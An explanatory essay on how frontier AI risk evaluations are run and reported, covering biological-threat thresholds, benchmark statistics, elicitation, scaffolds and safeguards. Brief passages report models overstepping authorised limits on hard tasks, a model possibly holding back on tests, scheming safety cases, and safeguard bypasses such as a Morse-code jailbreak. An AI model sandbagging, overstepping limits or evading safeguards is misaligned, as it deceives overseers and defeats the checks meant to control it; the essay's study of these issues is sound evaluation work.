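# Risk assessment of AI models when evaluation methods are not clearly reported

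## What is an AI risk evaluation, and who relies on the report of it?

An AI risk evaluation is a planned test of the abilities or tendencies that affect how much harm an AI model could cause. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests before a release to check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks, take over the work of AI researchers, or deceive the people overseeing it. They put the results in a document called the model report, which they usually publish alongside the model.

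Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that the results of a risk evaluation should determine whether a developer deploys a model and with what safeguards, if any. People outside the company did not watch the test and usually cannot rerun it, so what they can conclude about the risk depends mostly on what the developer reported.

### One test, from threat to release

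On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is for the general public and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is for vetted people and organisations. Version 5.2 followed in November, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for 5.1 describes biological testing in enough detail for readers to follow a single test from start to finish.

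An AI risk evaluation starts with a threat. Anthropic uses two, labelled CB-1 and CB-2 (for "chemical and biological"). A CB-1 model could significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon. A CB-2 model could replace the few world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new type of weapon. Each is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer or regulator says stronger safeguards are needed.

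Evaluators can't test for a catastrophe directly, so they choose tasks that an attacker would have to complete to cause one. For example, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety created the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of multiple-choice questions with images. The VCT is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that evaluators can use to test many models.

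Testers then try to bring out the model's best performance through prompting, tools, training and computing effort, which is called elicitation. A model with its safeguards on will decline many dangerous questions, and a refusal scores no better than not knowing the answer. Anthropic found its CB-1 tests prone to this problem and took several of the scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version without the safeguards. It had also updated the VCT so that newer models could use their extended reasoning.

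A multiple-choice test is easy to grade because a program can check each answer against a key. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, averaged over all trials. That score means little for risk without a baseline, a comparison score that usually comes from human experts or an earlier model. Expert virologists averaged 0.221. Anthropic treats any score at or above the experts' as notable, and the model's was more than two and a half times as high.

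Anthropic then had to judge the results as a whole. On two longer tasks, about designing the full process of acquiring a pathogen, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87 against a mark of 0.80. On a task about designing DNA fragments that evade the screening at gene-synthesis companies, it met all five criteria for only one pathogen in ten. Anthropic concluded that the model "may cross the CB-1 threshold" and treated it as though it had. It released the model with the safeguards for that level, which include classifiers that monitor use in real time, rewards for people who report ways around the protections, and security against theft of the model's weights.

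Anthropic reached the opposite decision on CB-2, although the model did well on two tests. It beat the 75th percentile of 57 skilled human participants at modelling and designing RNA sequences, and it passed Anthropic's mark on predicting which altered virus shells would assemble. Anthropic still judged that the model falls short of CB-2, because the experts who worked with it reported few novel ideas, poor strategic judgement and errors that took expertise to catch. A claim that test results show a model lacks a dangerous ability is a rule-out claim, and this one rests more on expert impressions than on any test score.

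That makes it hard to say what evidence would have changed the answer. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these documents at length, agreed when Anthropic again ruled out CB-2 for version 5.2, but he also asked for clarity on "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold" (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In June, Anthropic itself described the CB-2 decision for the earlier Mythos 5 as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

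Crossing a threshold does not necessarily stop a release either. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), dated two days after the Mythos 5.1 card, announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI strengthened its protections and released the model that day. Both companies released their models and used the thresholds to decide how heavily to guard them.

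### Benchmarks, uplift studies and red-teaming

A benchmark such as the VCT is convenient because evaluators can repeat it on the next model and compare the results. But answering exam questions about viruses is very different from making a virus.

A human uplift study addresses that gap by measuring whether people do better with the model than without it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting benchmark results, cites a definition that compares people using the model with people using the tools they already have, such as internet search. Researchers often assign participants to the groups at random, as in a drug trial, so that a difference in results is likely to come from the model rather than from differences between the people in each group.

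Anthropic's tabletop exercise for Mythos 5.1 is close to this but not quite the same. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the strongest generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. But every team had the model, so the exercise compared assisted specialists with assisted generalists. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but their estimate is no substitute for having a group attempt it without the model.

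In red-teaming, experts try to make the model misbehave, for example by looking for ways around its safeguards or testing how far it will help with a dangerous project. Anthropic had specialists develop catastrophic scenarios with the helpful-only model and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median was 2. Two of the chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. When three people can disagree that much, the result depends a good deal on which experts take part. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, written by outside researchers, accepted Anthropic's conclusion on CB-2 but objected that it relied on what may have been fewer than ten experts.

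### How firm is a score?

On the VCT, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, the older Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.55. Readers need statistics to judge whether such gaps are meaningful. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide on the website of Canada's industry department, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Readers want to know how the model would do on questions of that kind in general, but its score would have been somewhat different on another hundred. A confidence interval is a range around the score that allows for this chance variation. If evaluators repeatedly calculated a 95% interval, each time with fresh questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true success rate.

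If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 83 out of 100, it is about 3.8 percentage points, and a 95% interval extends roughly twice that far on each side of the score. Wilson's formula, a refinement that works better with small samples, gives 74% to 89%, the range in ISED's example. For a second model that scores 87 out of 100, the same formula gives 79% to 92%. The two ranges mostly overlap, and as ISED points out, there may be no statistical reason to believe that either model is better.

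Overlap is only a rough guide. Testing the difference between the two models' scores is more precise. Here the difference is 4 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way if the models' errors are independent. Distinguishing a gap that size from chance would take around 600 questions.

Anthropic's scores are fragile in the same way. On the older version of the VCT, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56, but the update reversed their order. Anthropic does not regard these shifts as meaningful differences in CB-1 capability. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap between the model's 0.58 and the experts' 0.221, because even on a test of only 50 questions, the confidence interval around the model's score would extend down only to about 0.44.

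A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation. If a model refused some of the questions, or an automatic grader repeatedly misread its answers, the whole interval will be in the wrong range, and its width won't reveal the error.

### From the model card to the system card

*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) recounts that before model cards, developers mainly compared models by their performance over a whole test set. Such an average can hide a model that works badly for one group of people. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages. Its nine sections would describe the model and its intended use, the training and test data, how the developers measured performance, the results across relevant factors, and ethical issues and cautions. Their two sample cards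 described a smile detector and a detector of toxic language. Central concerns included bias and whether a system suited the setting where someone meant to use it.

Developers now publish "model cards", "system cards" or "safety cards" and, as McCaslin and colleagues note, cite the results in them to support claims about how risky a model is. These documents are still called cards, but they have grown longer. The card for Mythos 5.1 runs past 200 pages, fewer than 20 of them on chemical and biological testing. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, put the June card at 319 pages.

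A single document may not contain all the information about an evaluation. Anthropic refers readers to earlier system cards for details of its CB-1 tests, and from time to time it publishes a separate risk report covering all its models. The system card for GPT-6 Astra is a web page, which OpenAI (2026) revised on 22 and 29 September, after the release, so a citation needs to include the date of the version used.

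### Good reporting and good testing

Reporting quality is how fully and clearly a developer describes a test. It is separate from the quality of the test itself, and McCaslin and colleagues say their standard covers only the reporting. A badly designed test can still be described completely. For example, Anthropic lists the pass marks and results for the DNA-screening task, then warns that the automatic scoring may reject approaches that would work and accept designs that would never yield a functioning virus. It plans to drop the test. Because Anthropic included this warning, readers know to give the result little weight.

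The RNA task has the opposite problem, since it may be a good test. Anthropic told its human participants to spend no more than two to three hours on it and limited the model to two hours of tool use and one million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The outside reviewers priced those tokens at $50, against specialist wages of roughly $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that the humans had two to ten times the resources. They suspected that the model could have done better with more. They could raise this doubt because Anthropic had published the limits, but they could not settle it without results showing how the score changes with the computing budget alone, which the card does not include.

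A long report can also be unclear on basic points. Anthropic says at the start of its summary of findings that all the evaluations there were run on the final version of Mythos 5.1, but two pages later it attributes several scores to the earlier helpful-only version. The later statement is more specific and presumably correct, but readers have to work that out themselves.

### Who reads the reports

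Regulators have to decide whether a developer's safeguards match the risk and whether to step in. Anderljung and colleagues argued that regulators cannot do this without information about how companies develop their models. Laws such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act now require companies to disclose some of that information.

An auditor has the narrower job of establishing whether a company's claims about its safety work are accurate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) aims to make that kind of third-party assessment rigorous. According to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want audits to be mandatory.

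Government institutes run their own tests, so they read a developer's report partly to decide what to test and partly to see whether its findings agree with theirs. The British institute, UK AISI, regards an independent evaluation as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities, and considers the science too young for an evaluation to certify that a system is safe.

These documents may serve buyers least. Miriam Vogel, head of EqualAI, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that most people encounter AI through banks, social media platforms and other companies that deploy it but did not build it. Such a company must decide whether a model is fit for its customers. A virology score from a version without safeguards is of almost no use to a bank making that decision. The bank needs results for the version it will run, on requests like those its customers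 will make, which is why ISED asks evaluators to state the context of use that a test represents.

Researchers read the report for flaws, checking whether they could repeat a test and whether its result supports the conclusion. They also use published scores to forecast when a dangerous ability might arrive. When reviewers checked the Mythos 5.1 card for flaws, they noticed that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of its chemical and biological findings, though it had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to examine for other risks. In July 2026 Axios reported that safety testing still depended on developers' willingness to work with outside evaluators.

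## Why does a missing method weaken a judgement of risk?

A developer who tests a model to decide whether its risk is acceptable draws three conclusions, each based on the one before. The developer concludes first that the model's score shows it has or lacks some ability, then that this puts the model above or below a capability threshold, and finally that the risk of releasing it is acceptable or not, given its position relative to the threshold and the safeguards around it. All three conclusions depend on how the developer ran the test, so readers who don't know how it was run can't check them.

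### From a score to a risk

Suppose a developer reports that a model scored 60% on a biology test. McCaslin and colleagues use this figure to illustrate how little a reader can infer about real-world risk from a score alone. Readers need to know the answer format before treating the score as evidence of an ability. If each question has five options and one right answer, random guessing scores about 20%. If the model must select every correct option without being told how many there are, random guessing scores only about 3%.

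Readers also need to know the number of questions, to work out the sampling error, and how the answers were graded, because grading programs sometimes give higher scores to models from their own family. If a report doesn't name the exact version tested, readers can't tell whether the result applies to the model on sale. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), for example, discloses that the company ran its full set of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests on an earlier version and only limited checks on the final one.

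The way a developer summarises results can change how risky a model appears. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported a mean score of 0.45 on a set of "creative biology" questions. The score rose to 0.81 when only the best of 30 attempts at each question was counted. Anthropic preferred the mean, arguing that an attacker could not tell which of the 30 answers was right. McCaslin and colleagues argue that the maximum may matter more when a single dangerous answer could do serious harm. The better measure depends on the kind of attacker being considered, and readers could weigh the two here because Anthropic published both.

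A well-described score may still support only a narrow claim. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) discusses DeepMind's structured argument that its models were not capable of scheming, meaning secretly working against the people in charge of them. Part of the argument relied on tests of situational awareness, the ability to work out and use facts about one's own circumstances. The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that the models did not reliably show the specific behaviours tested, such as lifting restrictions on themselves, but only weak support for the claim that the models lacked the basic situational awareness that would matter in real use.

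Readers can compare a model's ability with a threshold only if they know which threat the test represents and which scores would be reassuring or alarming. Anthropic published score ranges for two long virology tasks. A score below 50% would suggest that the model could not significantly help people with basic technical training, a score above 80% would suggest that it could, and a score in between would call for more testing. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other, so readers could see why Anthropic was concerned.

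Anthropic had no such marks for the creative biology questions. Nobody had yet measured how well human experts did on them, and Anthropic wrote that it was unclear where to set a passing score. It compared Opus 4 with the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, found similar scores, and treated this as weak evidence against a large increase in capability. If a developer compares each model only with the last one, capability can pass a dangerous level through a series of small increases, none of which looks alarming. Anthropic acknowledged this and did not rely on the test for a strong rule-out claim.

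Sometimes the missing detail is as small as the definition of a symbol, such as the "±" in the results of an Anthropic trial. Anthropic had groups of eight to ten people spend up to two days drafting a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group, which had only basic internet resources, scored 25% ± 13%. The group using Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63% ± 13%, an uplift of 2.53 times. Anthropic concluded that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk.

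Anthropic's account of the trial does not define the figures after the ± signs. If they are standard deviations, which describe how much individual participants varied, a rough 95% interval for the uplift runs from about 1.7 to 3.6. If they are standard errors of each group's average, the interval runs from about 0.8 to 7.5. Only the wider interval reaches 5, but both include 2.8, which fits Anthropic's judgement that the result was too close for it to rule the ability out.

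Judging a model's risk takes different information from judging whether it has crossed a threshold. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows an international safety standard that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. Readers therefore need to know who will have access to the model, how well its safeguards hold, and what else an attacker would need to cause harm.

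*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, separates three measurements that developers often use as stand-ins for danger. A test of hazardous knowledge overstates the risk if the model refuses hazardous requests. If the model refuses most requests but the few answers it does give are usable, its refusal rate understates the risk. A rating of how harmful the answers are covers only the requests that the model answered. If a developer publishes just one of these measurements, readers cannot tell how dangerous the model is in practice.

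### Why low scores need more explanation than high ones

A model that does well on a hard test usually has the ability being tested, but a model that does badly may easily have it too. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* (April 2025) therefore describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what the models could do. Better prompting, further training, longer attempts or a different scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and memory) might bring out more ability.

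Active safeguards can also produce a low score, as on Anthropic's CB-1 tests. OpenAI asked o3 and o4-mini long-form questions about five stages of creating a biological threat. The versions without safeguards scored above 20% on every stage, while the versions intended for release consistently refused all operational planning steps. But removing safeguards does not always give the highest score. On one of the long virology tasks, Anthropic found that the final versions of its models did better than the helpful-only versions, so it is safest to test and report both.

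The test itself can also be faulty. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a grading scheme that rejects correct answers because they use different units. Testers may also not think of the approach that works. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code, a flaw nobody discovered until after its release. It concluded that tests were not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

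An invented example shows the size of this effect. A reader starts out thinking a model is equally likely to have or lack a dangerous ability. A well-run test gives a high score to 95% of models with the ability and a low score to 95% of models without it. If the testers elicit the ability poorly, only half the models that have it get a high score. The table shows what the reader should believe after seeing the result.

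| Result | Chance that the model has the ability, after good elicitation | Chance that the model has the ability, after poor elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 95% | 91% |
| Low score | 5% | 34% |

Poor elicitation barely affects what a reader can conclude from a high score, but it matters much more for a low one. After a low score, the chance that the model has the ability is one in twenty if elicitation was good and about one in three if it was poor. A reader who doesn't know how hard the testers tried has to allow for both figures.

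This is a serious problem because developers rely heavily on low scores. Anthropic's 2025 card distinguishes rule-out evaluations from rule-in evaluations, which are meant to show that a model has crossed a threshold. Most of its tests were rule-out evaluations. Rule-in evaluations are harder to run and typically involve human uplift trials.

A high score can overstate a model's ability. OpenAI warned that a model with internet access may look up the answers, which would raise its score without showing that it could solve the problems itself. Anthropic found that models could reach very high scores on a set of computational biology tasks by searching the literature or drawing on what they had already seen in training. To judge a high score, readers mainly need to know whether the model could have found the answers somewhere and whether the grader was too lenient, which matter much more than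 the details of the prompting.

If red-teamers make 300 independent attempts to get a harmful answer and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, which may be far too high for a model with hundreds of millions of users. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that, when a harm is rare enough, no test of this kind within a fixed budget of attempts can give informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. The measured rate also depends on the scoring rule, since a strict judge who flags borderline answers will count more harm than a lenient one. A developer that reports "no harmful responses" without giving the number of attempts and its definition of "harmful" therefore tells readers very little about the risk.

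### Three reports from spring 2025

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind released some of the most detailed model reports of their time between April and June 2025. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared these reports with the standard by McCaslin and colleagues, found gaps in every report, and worked through one example from each company.

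OpenAI tested o3 on a version of the VCT in which the model selects a single answer to each question. o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio later ran both models in the format it recommends, where the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. A reader who saw only OpenAI's result would naturally conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at troubleshooting virology experiments.

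Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have reached its saturation point, where better models stop getting higher scores. This is plausible but unproven, because a score of 59% is far below full marks and OpenAI had used an early version of the test with slightly different questions. The human comparison also changed with the format. OpenAI gave an average human score of 40% for the single-answer version, whereas experts averaged 22.1% on the harder one. So o3 scored about one and a half times the human average on the single-answer version and twice the human average on the harder one.

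OpenAI did name the format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. But OpenAI did not warn that the format might affect the result. It gave such a warning for another test, ProtocolQA, explaining that it had turned 108 multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones to make them harder and more realistic.

Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro included labelled confidence intervals for the virology test, which the other two companies left out. But it compared the model's chemical and biological scores only with those of other Gemini models. Readers could see that 2.5 Pro was somewhat better than its predecessors, but could not tell whether any of them was good at biology. Reed and colleagues added human expert scores from published studies. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the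 other three.

The omission mattered because Google DeepMind treats low scores on multiple-choice questions as an indirect sign that a model is less likely to be able to help an attacker, as it explained in its later report on Gemini 3 Pro. The knowledge these questions test is necessary for causing harm, but not sufficient. Once a model does as well as experts, its score no longer offers that reassurance, and developers need other evidence, such as open-ended questions and red-teaming, to argue that it falls short of the threshold. Readers couldn't tell from the comparison with older Gemini models whether the model had reached that point.

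Reed and colleagues disclose that the virology experts whose scores were added took the harder multiple-response version of the test, while Gemini took the easier one. The experts would presumably have scored higher on the easier version, so the comparison overstates Gemini's performance relative to theirs.

The third example is a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons, which staff at the consultancy Deloitte wrote and Anthropic gave to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic published details including who wrote the questions, who graded the answers and what result would have caused concern, but it did not publish a sample question. Reed and colleagues point out that readers could not tell whether the test required recalling facts or planning, or whether a good answer was a broad summary or a detailed technical account. That affects how reassuring a low score is. A model that fails an easy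 quiz probably lacks the basics, but one that fails a very demanding planning exercise might still know enough to help a beginner.

With only 33 questions, chance can also affect the score considerably. For a hypothetical result of 20 correct answers (61%), the 95% Wilson interval is roughly 44% to 75%.

Anthropic reported that Opus 4 answered 17 of the 33 questions better than experts, against a threshold of 27. The same formula gives a range of about 35% to 67%, and the threshold was just over 80%, so sampling error alone is unlikely to have changed the conclusion. The effect of grading error is harder to assess, and Anthropic warned that human grading made the scores unreliable. The threshold also counts questions on which the model "matched or exceeded" the experts, while the result counts those it answered "better than experts". This may just be loose phrasing, but if Anthropic left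 ties out of the 17, the figure to compare with 27 would be higher by the number of ties, which Anthropic did not report.

A published interval might not have settled the matter, because developers calculate intervals in different ways. OpenAI's method for o3 measured how much the model's results varied over repeated attempts at the same problems, but it did not capture all the uncertainty from the choice of problems. OpenAI warned that its intervals could therefore be too narrow for very small tests.

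More recent reports can be clearer on these points. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam's VCT result covers only the text-only questions, 107 of the test's 279, and gives the experts' score on that subset, 21.1%. It also cautions that the test measures knowledge relevant to the risk and does not show whether the model could help someone carry out an attack from start to finish.

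### Would full reporting be enough?

Even if a developer fully reported a test, readers would learn what the model can do but not how much harm it is likely to cause. After Anthropic tightened its safeguards for Opus 4, Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined whether existing tests provided strong evidence about a model's ability to help amateurs develop biological weapons.

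Anthropic had acknowledged in the Opus 4 card that it was not sure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the real world, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model. One difficulty is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up in a laboratory and rarely write down. The experts Anthropic surveyed generally agreed that it was important, but some thought others overstated how much of a barrier it was. Describing a written test in more detail cannot resolve that disagreement.

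A different kind of study might help show how evaluation results relate to real-world risk. Google DeepMind called the gap between the two "an open question" and drew on preliminary results from a trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which randomly assigned novices to work on a biological task in a real laboratory with either language models or only the internet. The models included an earlier version of Gemini. Google DeepMind discussed the trial in its report but did not give the figures.

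Google DeepMind also redefined its thresholds to account for expected harm as well as ability. A definition closer to risk makes clear reporting more important, as the results for two models show. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the company's early-warning level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks under the old rules. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the early-warning level under the new rules, although it did significantly better on one set of biology benchmarks and showed no significant change on the VCT.

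Google DeepMind says the new rules are better calibrated to real-world harm, and they may well be. But it also describes its estimates of harm as highly uncertain because there is little historical data. Someone comparing the two models' results would need to know that the rules had changed, and to see the reasoning behind the harm estimates in order to judge whether the change was justified.

Companies have sometimes dealt with this uncertainty by assuming the worse case. OpenAI said in its *ChatGPT agent* system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards for that level anyway. Anthropic did much the same with Opus 4, and Google DeepMind has a formal category for cases where it cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold. A developer that takes this approach can act without knowing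 exactly how a test score translates into harm, but it still needs to recognise when a low score is too weak as evidence to rule the ability out, which depends on the method.

Better reporting can reveal that a model and the people it was compared with took different versions of a test, or that the model scored low mostly because it refused to answer. It can also let other researchers repeat the work and show that a broad claim rests on a narrow test. But it cannot make a written exam a substitute for a laboratory trial, or tell us how many people will attempt an attack.

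Full reporting of a test's method cannot establish that the model performed as well as it could. According to *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), tests of behaviour put a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound unless the model cooperates, since a capable model could behave exactly like one that lacks the ability. Even if a developer published every prompt, answer and grade, a claim that the model lacks an ability, based on those tests alone, would still assume that the model had not held back.

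## How much can the test conditions change a result?

A model can get very different scores on the same questions even when it isn't holding back. The score depends on the software used to run the test, the tools the model has, how many tries it gets, whether its safeguards are on, and who or what marks the answers. Researchers have measured some of these effects, the largest of which exceed 30 percentage points, and have warned about others without publishing figures.

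### The harness and the wording

A harness is the program that feeds test items to a model and scores the answers. In a well-known early case, people used different harnesses to test LLaMA 65B, which Meta released in 2023, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8, according to *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026).

MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the sampling error is below one point either way and cannot explain a 15-point gap. Guessing among the four options would score 25. LLaMA scored 39 points above that with one harness and only 24 above it with the other.

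Harnesses can differ in how they determine a model's answer. One may accept whichever letter the model writes, while another may instead compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the full text of each option. The same model can do well by one method and badly by the other. Batzner and colleagues treat both LLaMA scores as valid and keep them in a public database, each with the settings used.

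Answer format can matter about as much, as o3's virology scores of 59% and 44% suggest. The wording of the instructions also matters, but its effect is harder to estimate. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, draws on more than 500 benchmark runs in which 14 models worked as agents, carrying out tasks by taking actions with software. The agents often handled real technical failures well, such as a service timing out, but could fail when someone reworded a request without changing its meaning. The comment does not report the size of this effect, so rewording could cause an agent to fail one task in fifty or one in five.

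### Tools and scaffolds

A scaffold gives a model its tools and organises its work. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, June 2026) measured how much the choice of scaffold matters by running five models with three scaffolds on the same questions. GAIA tests general assistants on tasks that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace registered the hypotheses in advance and used 139 questions from the easier two of GAIA's three levels. Each model was given three attempts at every question with every scaffold, and 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs finished.

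In ReAct, the simplest scaffold, the model alternates between planning and using tools in a single loop. The planner-actor-rater scaffold has one role that plans, one that acts, and one that checks the answer and can send it back. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, the model writes a complete plan without any tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt. The table gives the share of correct answers on the harder questions, excluding runs that a software fault cut short.

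| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% |

A different model scores highest with each scaffold. Opus gained 28 points when it moved from ReAct to planner-actor-rater, which took it from about 20 points behind GPT-5.5 to 6 points ahead. With every scaffold, the confidence intervals of the best two models overlap, so the top model's lead could be due to chance, but Opus's deficit with ReAct is too large to be explained that way.

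The software fault makes the 28-point gap less certain. Anthropic's service began returning an error code that its own published software could not read. This spoiled 314 runs, all with Claude models on the two more structured scaffolds. If those runs count as wrong answers, the gap for Opus shrinks to 14 points, and GPT-5.5 leads with two of the three scaffolds. Neither counting the runs as wrong nor leaving them out is clearly right. The fault was unrelated to whether Opus could answer the question, but it affected runs long enough to have dropped their earlier steps, so the missing runs may have been on harder questions.

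Tools also account for some of the difference. The ReAct runs had a web browser instead of a search tool and had no text editor, so comparisons with ReAct mix the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools. The other two scaffolds had identical tools, but switching from one to the other more than halved Haiku's score, raised Gemini's by 11 points and barely changed Opus's. The way a scaffold organises the work can therefore matter a great deal by itself, though not for every model.

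Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. On the easier questions this held for the three Claude models, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, in the same order. A developer therefore can't assume that a strong model will show its ability with any reasonable scaffold, especially on hard tasks, which matter most for dangerous capabilities. Starace turned off the models' extended reasoning to control costs, and the gaps might be different with it on.

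Starace cites an effect of similar size from Pimpale and colleagues, who reported that Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, with little elicitation and 62.2% with more. But Starace also cites a study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks, in which scores shifted while the order of the models stayed stable. The GAIA results partly fit this pattern, since Sonnet came fourth and Haiku last with every scaffold, and only the three leading models changed places. A poor scaffold can easily reverse a small difference between models but is unlikely to hide a very large one.

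A recent and more extreme case is ARC-AGI-3, a test that gives a model interactive puzzles without telling it the rules or the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, uses a standard setup that lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with this setup in September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9% with a "provider adapter", a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, led with the higher score.

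The gap remained when GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. According to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quoted that month, the model scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% on the standard setup. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) also reports the 100% score. The title of *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) overstates the adapter's role, because no adapter can solve the puzzles without a model. Both scores measure the model and its setup together, so a reader who sees only one cannot tell how much the result would change under the other setup.

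### Attempts, versions and access

Testers can report a model's average success rate across attempts, or they can count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The choice of scoring method can change a score as much as a scaffold can, as it did when Opus 4 was tested on creative biology questions.

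Allowing more attempts can hide the difference between two models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version in 6 of 10. If those rates are accurate, the newer version is twice as likely to succeed on a single attempt. With five attempts each, the early version would succeed at least once 83% of the time and the newer version 99% of the time, so they would look much more alike.

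The two versions may not differ as much as 3 and 6 suggest. If they were equally able, chance would split their nine successes in 20 attempts at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. The newer version also solved a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. That makes a real improvement more likely, but its size is still uncertain. Anyone who judged the newer version by the early version's result could have underestimated it considerably, even though both had the same name.

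Batzner and colleagues warn that the same model can also give different results through different providers, or with different versions of the software that runs it. For example, a provider might serve a compressed copy that is cheaper to run, or set a lower limit on answer length. Test results from one provider may therefore not apply to the model a customer uses through another.

### Safeguards, and the case of Zero Energy

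Safeguards can determine whether a test measures what a model can do or what it will agree to do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that try to get round its cybersecurity safeguards, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra is much better at hacking. The chance of getting round the safeguards also depends on the number of attempts. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of succeeding, someone who made five would succeed at least once 36% of the time. OpenAI watches for suspicious accounts, which should make repeated attempts harder than this calculation implies.

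A comparison between two models is unreliable when the developer states the safeguards for only one of them. In its launch announcement, OpenAI described a new test of whether a model oversteps its authorised limits when a task is very hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol "without production safeguards" did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases. In the sentence reporting these results, OpenAI did not state whether Astra's safeguards were on. If they were off, the improvement came from the model itself, but if they were on, they might account for some or all of it.

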